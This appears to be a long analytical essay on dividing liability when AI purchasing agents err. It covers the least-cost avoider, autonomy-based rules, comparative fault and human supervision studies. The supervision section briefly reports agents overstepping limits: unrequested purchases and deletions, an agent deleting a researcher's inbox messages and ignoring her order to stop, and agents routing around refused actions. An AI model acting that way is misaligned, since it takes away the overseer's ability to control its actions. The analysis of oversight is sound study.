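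Strangers may not know which of them is the least-cost avoider. A buyer usually cannot see whether the seller runs a check, and the seller cannot tell whether an employee reads the orders or clicks through them. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that parties in this position take too little care. A precaution by either party lowers the risk of liability for both, so each has some reason to leave it to the other. In their model, fines for omitting a precaution work better than liability because a fine applies whether or not an accident follows. But they assume an ideal regulator, and no regulator currently inspects the order checks of sales agents.

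### When only the buyer knows the right quantity

Now suppose the catalogue is correct and the mistake is in the order. The firm needs 1,000 units, but its purchasing assistant drafts an order for 1,000 packs of ten. Only the employee knows how many units the firm needs. The seller's records are consistent, so its automatic check does not catch the mistake.

With the other figures unchanged, the total is $80 an order with the review only, $102 with the check only and $82 with both. The change in who has the information needed to spot the error has made the buyer the least-cost avoider, although both agents are as autonomous as before.

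The seller's check might catch only some of these errors, by comparing the order with the customer's past purchases. At $2 an order, it would still beat the human review if it caught more than 22% of them.

A confirmation message might do better than either precaution alone. Suppose the sales agent replied that the order came to 10,000 units and asked the buyer to confirm. The employee would only have to compare two numbers, which might cut the cost of the review to $5 without making it less reliable. The total cost would then be $47, made up of $2 for the message, $5 for the review and $40 of remaining loss. The cheapest solution needs both the seller and the employee, because the seller can supply the number of units cheaply but only the employee can recognise it as wrong.

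The buyer could also enter its requirements in a stock system that the purchasing assistant can read, so that the assistant could make the comparison itself. The buyer would still be the least-cost avoider, but it would prevent the loss through how it set up its agent rather than through the person who approves the orders.

### Choosing who should do the weighing

Courts seldom have figures like these, and an agent's error rate can change whenever its developer changes the model. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposes a test that avoids much of the calculation. The court looks for the "best decision maker", the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the comparison. That party bears the loss whether or not it was careful, and the court does not have to decide which precaution would have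 been right.

In the original example, the seller is probably the best decision maker. It knows what a check would cost, can find out how often its orders go wrong, and can change its agent's settings. When only the employee knows the right quantity, the buyer is the better choice.

The two approaches differ most over *residual loss*, the expected loss that remains after everyone has taken due care. The seller's check leaves a residual loss of $20 an order. Under the Hand formula, the seller has done enough, so buyers bear that $20. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticises the formula because it lets people who create reasonable risks leave the cost with others, so they engage in too much of the risky activity. The seller would have little reason to send fewer orders through an unattended agent. If it were strictly liable as the best decision maker, it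 would also pay the $20 and have a reason to install a better check when one became available.

The test is harder to apply when one company has the knowledge and another has the controls. The developer of the sales agent may know how often it misreads pack sizes across thousands of customers, but have no access to this seller's stock records. The seller has the records but may never have seen an error before this one.

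### Should liability follow autonomy?

A court could avoid some of these inquiries by looking at the agent's autonomy level. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes shifting liability from the user to the developer as autonomy rises. At levels 1 and 2 of its five-level scale, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight and the user remains largely liable. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility starts to move towards the companies that build the agent, and at level 5 they bear most of it. The paper also suggests that strict liability may suit level 5 agents, and perhaps level 4 agents that lack checks such as approval for transactions.

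Their model is British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer promptly compensates people hurt by a car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, if a car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, the "Authorised Self-Driving Entity", typically the carmaker or software developer, is responsible for the offence. The person in the driver's seat is not, but remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts.

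For cars, this fits the least-cost avoider principle well. Someone in a self-driving car can do little about how it brakes, while the manufacturer can improve the braking of every car it sells. A regulator must also authorise the car before it goes on the road, so its owner has some assurance that it is safe.

The seller in the purchasing example, by contrast, decided that its agent could accept orders of any size, and it could have set a limit or paid $2 for a check. If the sales agent's level 5 rating moved most of the liability to the developer, the seller would lose much of its reason to do either. A rule based on autonomy alone would also give the same result in both versions of the example, since the assistant is at level 4 and the sales agent at level 5 in each, even though the least-cost avoider is the seller in one and the buyer in the other.

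Soder and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. No authority approves AI agents as British law requires for self-driving cars, so they want users to take more care in choosing one. They also warn that users who expected to be "off the hook" for the damage might carelessly deploy highly autonomous agents, and conclude that neither side should escape liability entirely. When they wrote, no such self-driving cars were on British roads, so the 2024 Act had produced little evidence about whether its incentives work.

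Their scale has two further weaknesses. It divides everyone into users and developers, but a company that configures and runs an agent for its own customers is partly both. It also combines an agent's range of tasks and its user's control in a single level. An agent that sells one company's components with almost no supervision has a narrow range of tasks but little user control, so its level is unclear.

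Soder and colleagues hope that higher liability at level 5 would encourage developers to add control points, such as payment approvals. It might, but a developer could also add an approval button that nobody has time to use properly, then argue that its agent belongs at a lower level. A rule based on whether the control worked would be harder to exploit.

An agent's autonomy level is still useful evidence because it indicates when each party could have acted. The user of a supervised agent can stop a bad order just before it goes out. The user of a fully autonomous agent has to act earlier, by choosing a suitable agent, limiting what it can spend and connecting it to reliable data. The developer's work matters more at higher levels, but the user can still help prevent harm.

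The British approach of naming a responsible company in advance could be useful even without an autonomy scale. *Embodied AI* (2025), which concerns robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends that policymakers define notions like the Authorised Self-Driving Entity to make clear who is responsible for operating such systems. With a company already named, victims would avoid much of the search through the chain, and that company could still seek repayment from a party that could have prevented the loss more cheaply.

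### Developers or deployers?

The economic case for holding developers liable rests largely on scale. A developer can build a precaution once and use it for every customer. If a quantity check costs $200,000 to build and covers a million orders, the development cost is 20 cents an order. A seller that built the same check for its own 5,000 orders would spend $40 on each. Developers can also change how the model behaves, which their customers usually cannot.

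In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue adds that the party that pays should be one that liability can influence, the "cheapest *deterrable* cost avoider". He argues that consumers often respond poorly to the threat of bearing a loss, partly because of cognitive biases. For physical injuries, he would make manufacturers and deployers pay regardless of fault. That rule would not cover the firm's surplus components, and a professional buyer is probably easier to deter than a consumer.

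European law has moved some way towards strict liability for producers. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes producers strictly liable for defects, including those that arise when a system learns after its release. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 2026. It compensates only natural persons, however, so the purchasing firm could not use it to recover its $100,000.

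Deployers know the conditions the agent works in. The seller knows how many units are in a pack, what a normal order looks like and which customers are new. It also decides whether the agent runs unattended. A developer that serves many industries cannot set a sensible order limit for all of them.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) cites the American rule that makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling a human agent. He suggests a comparable rule for the organisations that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The existing rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. The limit may matter little in the purchasing example, because a seller can foresee quantity errors without knowing how its agent will make them.

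The answer often depends on what the developer supplied. If the sales agent came with a quantity check and the seller left it off, the seller could have prevented the loss more cheaply. If the agent had no such check and could not accept one, the developer probably could have, unless the seller could easily have chosen a better product. If the check was there but off by default, the developer could have prevented many losses at almost no cost by changing the default, although a seller that knew about the setting could also have turned it on.

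Good records make these distinctions easier to prove. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an architecture that records who set an agent's scope and who approved each action the agent referred to a person. Such records would distinguish the seller that removed an order limit from the developer that never offered one. But the companies with the most at stake may also design the records. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* analyses this problem in medicine, where the best liability rule depends on how well the record separates errors the AI could control from other causes of harm. Developers can shape both that record and the system's recommendations. A developer of purchasing agents could likewise log every human approval in detail but record little about how its model read the catalogue.

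### Kolt's two criteria

Kolt rejects culpability as the main basis for dividing liability among the people behind an agent, because they could point to its autonomy to deny blame. He also warns that agency law, applied too simply, would reward companies for exercising less control.

He would instead look at each party's ability to prevent harm beforehand and its resources to remedy the harm afterwards. A court could consider what information a party had (such as safety test results), whether it could change the agent's design or operation, and what technical and financial means it had.

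Kolt's criterion, the ability to prevent harm, is close to Calabresi's principle. It has the advantage that a seller that could have supervised its agent or limited its orders cannot benefit from having done neither. But it is less exact, because a party able to prevent harm may not be the one able to do so at the lowest cost. In the original example, the buyer could have prevented the error, but only at 20 times the seller's cost per order.

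The resources criterion mainly makes compensation more likely, though it also has some effect on prevention. If the catalogue company has only $10,000, a possible $100,000 judgment gives it little more reason to be careful than a $10,000 one. Calabresi counted failure to compensate a victim as a cost of accidents, but Posner answers that compensation mostly transfers money between parties and leaves society no richer.

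The two criteria can also point to different companies. The catalogue company might be able to correct its entry for a few cents but be close to insolvency, while the developer of the underlying model has billions of dollars but has never heard of the component. If the developer paid because it was rich, the catalogue company would have less reason to correct its data. Requiring the catalogue company to carry insurance would work better, if its premiums reflected its error rate. Where no insurance exists, the second criterion makes most sense for choosing between parties that could have prevented the loss at similar cost.

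### The person who only looks like the cheapest avoider

Segal (2026) argues in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* that tort law should stop applying Calabresi's principle to AI. In older kinds of accident, he writes, the party best placed to prevent the harm was often also best placed to judge the costs and benefits. With AI, the person closest to the harm, such as a doctor, driver or loan officer, often appears to be the cheapest avoider but has no meaningful control over the risks that led to it.

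The employee who approved the order fits this description. A click might cost the buyer 50 cents of staff time, against $2 for the seller's check, and a court that compared only those prices would choose the buyer. But if a hurried click catches only 2% of the errors, the total cost is $98.50 an order, compared with $22 for the seller's check. The 60% in the table assumes a careful review. Experiments on human supervision are a better guide to the share of errors employees actually catch than their job descriptions are.

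Segal would place liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best able to observe, evaluate and govern risk across a whole system. Factors that would help identify this party include control over the training data, the model's architecture and the monitoring infrastructure, and the ability to see risks across a whole population.

This last sign counts strongly in his favour. A firm that places 200 orders a year would meet a one-in-1,000 error about once every five years, and would probably treat it as bad luck. A developer whose agents handle a million orders a year would have about 1,000 such errors to study. If they all came from the same misreading of pack sizes, the developer could correct the model for everyone.

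His case against the cheapest cost avoider is weaker. Someone with no meaningful control over a risk cannot avoid it cheaply, so a court that chose the employee would have misapplied Calabresi's principle. Segal builds his proposal on the best decision maker test, which already guards against this mistake by requiring that the party be able to act on what it knows.

Segal's signs also tend to point to developers, even when the relevant knowledge is local. A developer can control the training data without knowing that one customer needs 1,000 units. In a chain of several companies' agents, there may also be no one who governs the whole system. The sales agent's developer can monitor its own product but may know nothing about how the catalogue company collects its data.

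Concentrating liability on the developer could also weaken the seller's reason to run its $2 check. The developer might require sellers to run the check as a condition of using its agent, or charge more to those that refuse. Either approach is plausible for a common precaution such as a quantity limit, but much less so for one that depends on what a single customer knows. The developer would usually be liable under both Segal's test and Calabresi's for a misreading that recurs across thousands of orders, but Calabresi's test gives the better answer when only the buyer or the seller could recognise the mistake.

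## How much can a human supervisor actually prevent?

A person can stop a supervised agent, so it seems safer than an autonomous one. In the purchasing example, the value of the buyer's review depended on assuming that a careful employee catches 60% of errors. Recent experiments with AI agents suggest that people often catch fewer and tend to feel confident about work where they missed an error.

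### Automation bias and the loss of vigilance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It often occurs with a loss of *vigilance*, or sustained attention, because people struggle to stay alert for a rare failure in a system that nearly always works. Psychologists studied both problems in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that people who hand routine work to a machine lose the practice they need to take over when it fails.

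*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 people with at least basic programming skills supervised a coding agent. Each person completed six tasks. In two of them, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

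Of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, participants fixed 28 (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Performance improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out, which suggests that feedback or practice helps.

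If the review of the purchasing order caught 39% of errors, it would cost $40 and leave $61 of expected loss, for a total of $101 an order, compared with $100 if nobody took any precaution. Checking a quantity may well be easier than finding a bug, but the buyer's employee has much less reason to expect an error, because only one order in 1,000 contains a pack-size error, while a third of the programming tasks hid a silent defect.

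People without a software background also allow many actions that users didn't request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 96 of the 238 unrequested ones (40%), and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

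Asking people less often did not help in this study. For a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. This group allowed 46% of the unrequested actions. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. No real money was at stake, and some people may have been happy to get the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a lapse. Yan recruited part of the third group later, which makes that comparison less reliable.

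### How people supervise agents at work

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A careful user would do the same if 93% of the requests were harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, similarly warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

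*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems. The reports leave out cases where a user stopped an agent in time, so they cannot show how often user review fails.

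Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work. The reasons for interrupting partly support that interpretation. In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, but in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate does not measure how many errors users missed.

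Supervision also becomes less common as tasks get harder. When agents acted through Anthropic's interface for outside developers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each user instruction led to around ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A pack-size error would usually arise in a decision about how to do the task, because the buyer's employee knows that the firm needs components, while the assistant works out how many packs to order.

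Approving an action at the last moment is only one way to supervise. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it while it worked and reviewed the results afterwards. A buyer that caps the size of its assistant's orders may therefore supervise the assistant better than one that makes an employee approve every order.

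### Measuring a supervisor's contribution

An approval step gives a person a role but doesn't show how much that person influences the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of that influence in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Their measure uses *entropy*, written H, which is how unpredictable something is, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

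Let Y be the machine's recommendation and X the person's decision, which the system then carries out. The person's causal responsibility is

Responsibility = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)

H(X) is how unpredictable the person's decisions are, and H(X | Y) is how unpredictable they remain once the recommendation is known. H(X, Y) is the unpredictability of the decisions and recommendations together. A person who always follows the machine scores 0, provided the recommendations vary, and one whose decisions are unrelated to the recommendations scores 1.

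Suppose purchasing software recommends approving 50 of 100 orders and rejecting the rest. The employee follows 45 recommendations of each kind and overrules the other five. The software's recommendations and the employee's decisions both split evenly, so H(Y) and H(X) are each 1 bit. The four combinations occur 45, 5, 5 and 45 times, which gives H(X, Y) = 1.47 bits. The employee's responsibility is (1.47 − 1) ÷ 1, or 47%. If the employee overruled the software in one case in 100, that share would fall to about 8%.

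The score counts every departure from the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. An employee who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100% while preventing very little, and one who approved everything would have no score, because the formula would divide zero by zero. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a particular bad order. It assumes that people and machines behave consistently over time and does not account for how long a decision takes.

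The model predicts that a person who makes the best use of a machine will contribute less as the machine improves. In Douer and Meyer's main example, an automated weapon that picks out targets, the person's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects. In the model, having to approve each attack gives the person no more influence than being able only to veto it.

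In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared these predictions with what people do. Sixty students played factory inspectors and judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to have taller rectangles, but the heights of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green signal showed how a machine had classified the item, and the students learned after each item whether they had been right. The researchers varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and whether the machine classified 69% or 87% of items correctly.

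| Student's own ability | Machine's accuracy | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 69% | 77% |
| Lower | Higher | 12% | 46% |
| Higher | Lower | 87% | 85% |
| Higher | Higher | 47% | 60% |

Most predictions were fairly close, but there was a large gap when students with poor information used a good machine. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the machine too often. They would have done better by always following its signal. In a second experiment with 30 students, the same combination again had a predicted value of 12% and a measured value of 43%.

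The students had a fairly accurate sense of how much they contributed. On a seven-point scale, those with lower ability rated their contribution at 2.5 with the better machine and 4.3 with the worse one. These ratings depended more on how good the machine seemed than on the student's actual contribution.

These students trusted a machine too little, whereas the programmers had accepted too much of an agent's work. Different feedback may partly explain this. The students could see each item for themselves and learned at once whether they were right, while the programmers received finished work that appeared to pass. A person can thus affect outcomes a good deal without preventing many losses, and some of that effect may be new mistakes.

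### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

The car detected Herzberg six seconds before the impact, KJZZ (2018) reported from the investigators' preliminary findings. The system did not identify the need for emergency braking until 1.3 seconds before the impact, and Uber had not designed it to warn the driver of a possible collision. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system could not determine whether Herzberg was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Police concluded that Vasquez had been watching a television show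 on her phone, which her lawyers disputed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

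The NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its drivers weakly and failing to address their growing complacency. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars, and it rarely reviewed the recordings of its drivers. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reported that Herzberg's impairment and her crossing outside a crosswalk also contributed to the crash.

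Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. In 2019 the county prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber ended its self-driving tests in Arizona and agreed in 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora.

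On Judge Hand's reasoning about the missing barge attendant, Vasquez's inattention matters because a watchful driver would probably have prevented the death. But Uber might also have prevented it, perhaps at lower cost, by reviewing its recordings, keeping the second employee or giving the driver an earlier warning. The NTSB later treated inattention as a hazard for companies to manage. AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash* reports the agency's recommendation that states require applicants for autonomous-vehicle road tests to submit a plan for dealing with inattention.

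### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a person who had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

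A company can unintentionally create a moral crumple zone by giving someone a duty without the means to carry it out. Douer and Meyer call this a "responsibility-authority double bind". Observers may still blame that person. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder to avoid.

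The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and probably enough time to use them. Critics of the idea can fairly say that a supervisor who accepts a duty should answer for neglecting it, since other people rely on it. Uber built its system expecting a person to be watching, and Herzberg had no say in the arrangement. Supervisors would also have less reason to pay attention if they never had to answer for a lapse.

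This reply is convincing when the supervisor chose to do something else. It is weaker when the supervisor's attention drifted after hours in which nothing went wrong, because good intentions do not reliably keep people alert. It fails when nobody could have done the job, as when an employee has only seconds to check each order, because agreeing to a duty does not make it possible to perform. Even when the supervisor is careless, the employer is also at fault if it knew how attention fades and designed the job carelessly.

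In a commercial dispute, the buyer's employee would seldom pay for the surplus components personally, because vicarious liability generally makes the employer pay. The moral crumple zone would then protect other companies, because the seller, the catalogue company and the developers could all point to the employee's click and argue that the buyer had its chance to stop the order. Segal's objection to the cheapest cost avoider is based on this situation.

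### When approval is a real precaution

Whether an employee's approval click should count against the buyer depends on what the employee could realistically have done when asked to approve the action. Approval is a real precaution only if the employee has enough time, useful information, the competence to judge that information, and the power to stop the action.

Time is the easiest of these to check. If the buyer's staff cost $60 an hour, the $40 review takes 40 minutes, and one employee can complete 12 in an eight-hour day. An employee who has to approve 240 orders a day has two minutes for each. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Participants probably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so the gap does not show that more time alone would have been enough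 to catch it.

The information has to show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a routine-looking request to run a setup script, where approval authorises any code hidden inside. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action. For the purchasing employee, "10,000 units for $111,000" would be far more useful than "1,000 packs".

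The employee also needs a source that does not share the agent's error. If the approval screen takes its pack size from the same faulty catalogue, the screen will show 1,000 units and the order will look correct. The earlier calculation for using both precautions is valid only if the employee's review and the seller's check fail independently. If both relied on the catalogue, the second would add little protection against this error.

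Skill at the task seems to matter more than experience with AI agents. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A buyer would probably benefit more from an approver who knows the components than from one who knows the purchasing software.

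The power to stop an agent must work in practice. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents often look for another way to finish a task, so refusing one action may not be enough. An employee may also have the power only on paper, if a manager penalises anyone who holds up orders.

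Anthropic advises governments not to require a person to approve every action an agent takes. It would prefer them to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, but the experiments support its doubts about constant approval. Its alternative suits programming better than purchasing, because a programmer can usually test code and undo a change, whereas a seller may ship 10,000 components before anyone notices the mistake. For large orders that are hard to reverse, it makes sense to stop the agent before it places the order and give someone time to check it properly.

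A company can test whether its approvals work by occasionally inserting draft orders with known errors and counting how many its employees reject. It withdraws these orders before they reach a seller. A court could ask for the results, along with the number of orders each employee had to review and what the screen showed them.

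## How does comparative fault divide the loss?

The least-cost avoider principle usually puts a whole loss on one party. Most American courts can instead divide it by *comparative fault*, which assigns every careless party, including the victim, a percentage of the blame. Comparative fault would matter in the purchasing example if the contract for 10,000 units stood and the buyer sued the seller and the catalogue company for carelessly giving the buyer a false pack size. The buyer would first have to persuade the court to allow a tort claim for a purely financial loss.

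Suppose a jury puts 40% of the fault on the buyer, whose employee approved the order within seconds; 45% on the seller, which ran no quantity check; and 15% on the catalogue company, which got the pack size wrong. Another jury might well choose other numbers. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a jury considers how careless each party was and how strongly that carelessness contributed to the harm. The Restatement gives no formula for combining the two, although researchers have tried to calculate the second.

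### When the victim is partly at fault

The old common-law rule, *contributory negligence*, bars a victim who was even slightly at fault from recovering anything. A handful of American states still apply it, and the buyer would get nothing there. *Pure comparative fault* subtracts only the victim's share of the loss. The buyer would recover $45,000 from the seller and $15,000 from the catalogue company, for a total of $60,000. Even a buyer that was 90% at fault would recover $10,000.

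Most states use a compromise that subtracts the victim's share of fault but bars recovery at a threshold. Under a 50% bar, a victim who is 50% or more at fault gets nothing. Under a 51% bar, a victim who is exactly 50% at fault can still recover half. At 40% fault, the buyer recovers $60,000 under either rule. If the jury had assigned the buyer 50% of the fault, the buyer would recover $50,000 under the 51% bar and nothing under the 50% bar.

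Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) call such a threshold a "cliff", because a slightly different judgment of the employee's click could cost the buyer $50,000. They cite research which found that juries put more than half the fault on the victim less often in states with a 51% bar than in states with pure comparative fault. Juries may have kept the victim's share low enough to avoid the bar, but a comparison between states cannot establish that.

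Long chains can make the bar harsher in the few states, such as Wisconsin, that compare the victim's fault with each defendant's separately. Most states compare it with the combined fault of all the defendants. Under Wisconsin's rule, the buyer could recover from the seller, at 45%, but not from the catalogue company, at 15%. When more companies share the defendants' 60%, each company's share is more likely to fall below the buyer's, which would bar recovery from that company.

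### When one company cannot pay

Now suppose the seller is insolvent. Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share, so the buyer gets $15,000 from the catalogue company and loses the rest. Under *joint and several liability*, the buyer can collect the whole recoverable $60,000 from the catalogue company. The catalogue company could then claim $45,000 back from the seller, but would recover little or none of it.

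Some states reallocate the missing share among the remaining parties, in proportion to their fault. Here the buyer and the catalogue company split the seller's $45,000 in the ratio 40 to 15. The catalogue company ends up paying

15 ÷ (40 + 15) × $100,000 ≈ $27,300

| Rule, if the seller cannot pay | Buyer receives | Buyer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $15,000 | $85,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at 51% or more | $15,000 | $85,000 |
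| Proportional reallocation | about $27,300 | about $72,700 |
| Joint and several liability | $60,000 | $40,000 |

Defenders of joint and several liability argue that a victim should not lose compensation because one wrongdoer cannot pay, when another also helped to cause the whole loss. But the rule can be very hard on a minor contributor. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a defendant who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss may have to pay $99,000 because the victim prefers to collect from the richer of two defendants.

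Reallocation seems the fairest rule for the purchasing example, since the buyer was more careless than the catalogue company and should bear part of the insolvent seller's share. A victim with no fault would take on none of that share, so the solvent defendant would pay for the whole loss, as under joint and several liability.

Lawmakers and researchers have begun to choose among these rules for AI. Colorado's 2026 law replacing its AI Act divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The rule covers discrimination claims over important decisions that certain automated systems influenced. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, partly because their mock jurors often shifted the software's share of the blame onto the victim or the user.

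### Employees, suppliers and software

Under the Restatement, an employer bears its employee's whole share of the fault, even where several liability is the general rule. If the jury had split the buyer's 40% into 25% for the employee who clicked and 15% for the managers who gave that employee 240 orders a day, the buyer's recovery would still fall by the full 40%. The seller therefore gains nothing by proving that the employee, rather than the company, was careless.

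A jury cannot assign a share of fault to software, so if the sales agent did something foolish, the jury has to find a person or company whose carelessness let it happen. That could be the seller, which let the agent accept orders of any size, or the developer, which left out a quantity check. The developer is a supplier, not the seller's employee, so the seller does not automatically bear the developer's share. If the jury assigned 20 of the seller's 45 percentage points to the developer instead, then under several liability the buyer would have to sue the developer as well or lose $20,000.

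Nguyen and colleagues regard the split between developer and deployer as mostly a matter for contract law, because the two companies can agree in advance who will bear the cost of a malfunction. Their agreement determines which company ultimately pays, but it cannot remove the buyer's claim, because the buyer never signed it.

A court could also treat the sales agent like an employee of the seller. The seller would then be liable for anything the agent did that would have been careless in a human sales clerk, and the buyer would not need to find out who wrote which part of the software. But it would be hard to decide what a careful clerk would have done in place of a program that handles thousands of orders an hour.

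### The last clear chance

Before comparative fault spread, courts softened contributory negligence with a cruder rule, the *last clear chance* doctrine. Under this doctrine, a careless victim recovers in full if the defendant had the last opportunity to prevent the harm. It grew from the English case *Davies v. Mann* (1842), in which a man tied his donkey's forefeet together and left it on a public road, where a wagon ran it over. The owner recovered despite his carelessness because the wagon's driver could still have avoided the donkey. Defendants can also use the doctrine, in which case a victim who had the last clear chance recovers nothing.

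This sounds worrying for a person whose job is to give final approval. Suppose the sales agent had replied that the order came to 10,000 units, and the employee had clicked "confirm" without reading. The buyer would bear all $100,000 because the employee had the last chance to stop the order, even though the catalogue company and the seller had created the problem. A company could then shift its losses just by making sure that someone else gave the final approval.

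This applies only if the chance to prevent the loss was "clear." If the confirmation had repeated the false pack size and shown 1,000 units, the employee would have had the last chance to stop the order but no reason to do so.

In the original example, the sales agent acted last, by accepting the order. The older Restatement (Second) of Torts distinguishes victims who could no longer protect themselves from victims who were merely inattentive. If the agent accepted too quickly for the buyer to withdraw, the buyer was helpless, and it would be enough that the seller should have discovered the danger. If the employee still had time to notice the mistake, the seller must have known of the buyer's situation and had reason to realise that the employee was not paying attention. Nobody at the seller knew, because nobody was watching. The legal result, worth $100,000, could therefore depend on how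 many seconds passed between the approval and the acceptance.

Most states that adopted comparative fault abandoned last clear chance as a separate rule. A jury can still consider who acted last when it sets the percentages, and doing so might raise the buyer's share of fault from 40% to 50%. The buyer would then recover somewhat less under pure comparative fault, but nothing in a state with a 50% bar.

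### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* is one of the few disputes over automated systems to end in a verdict that gave each party a numerical share of the fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

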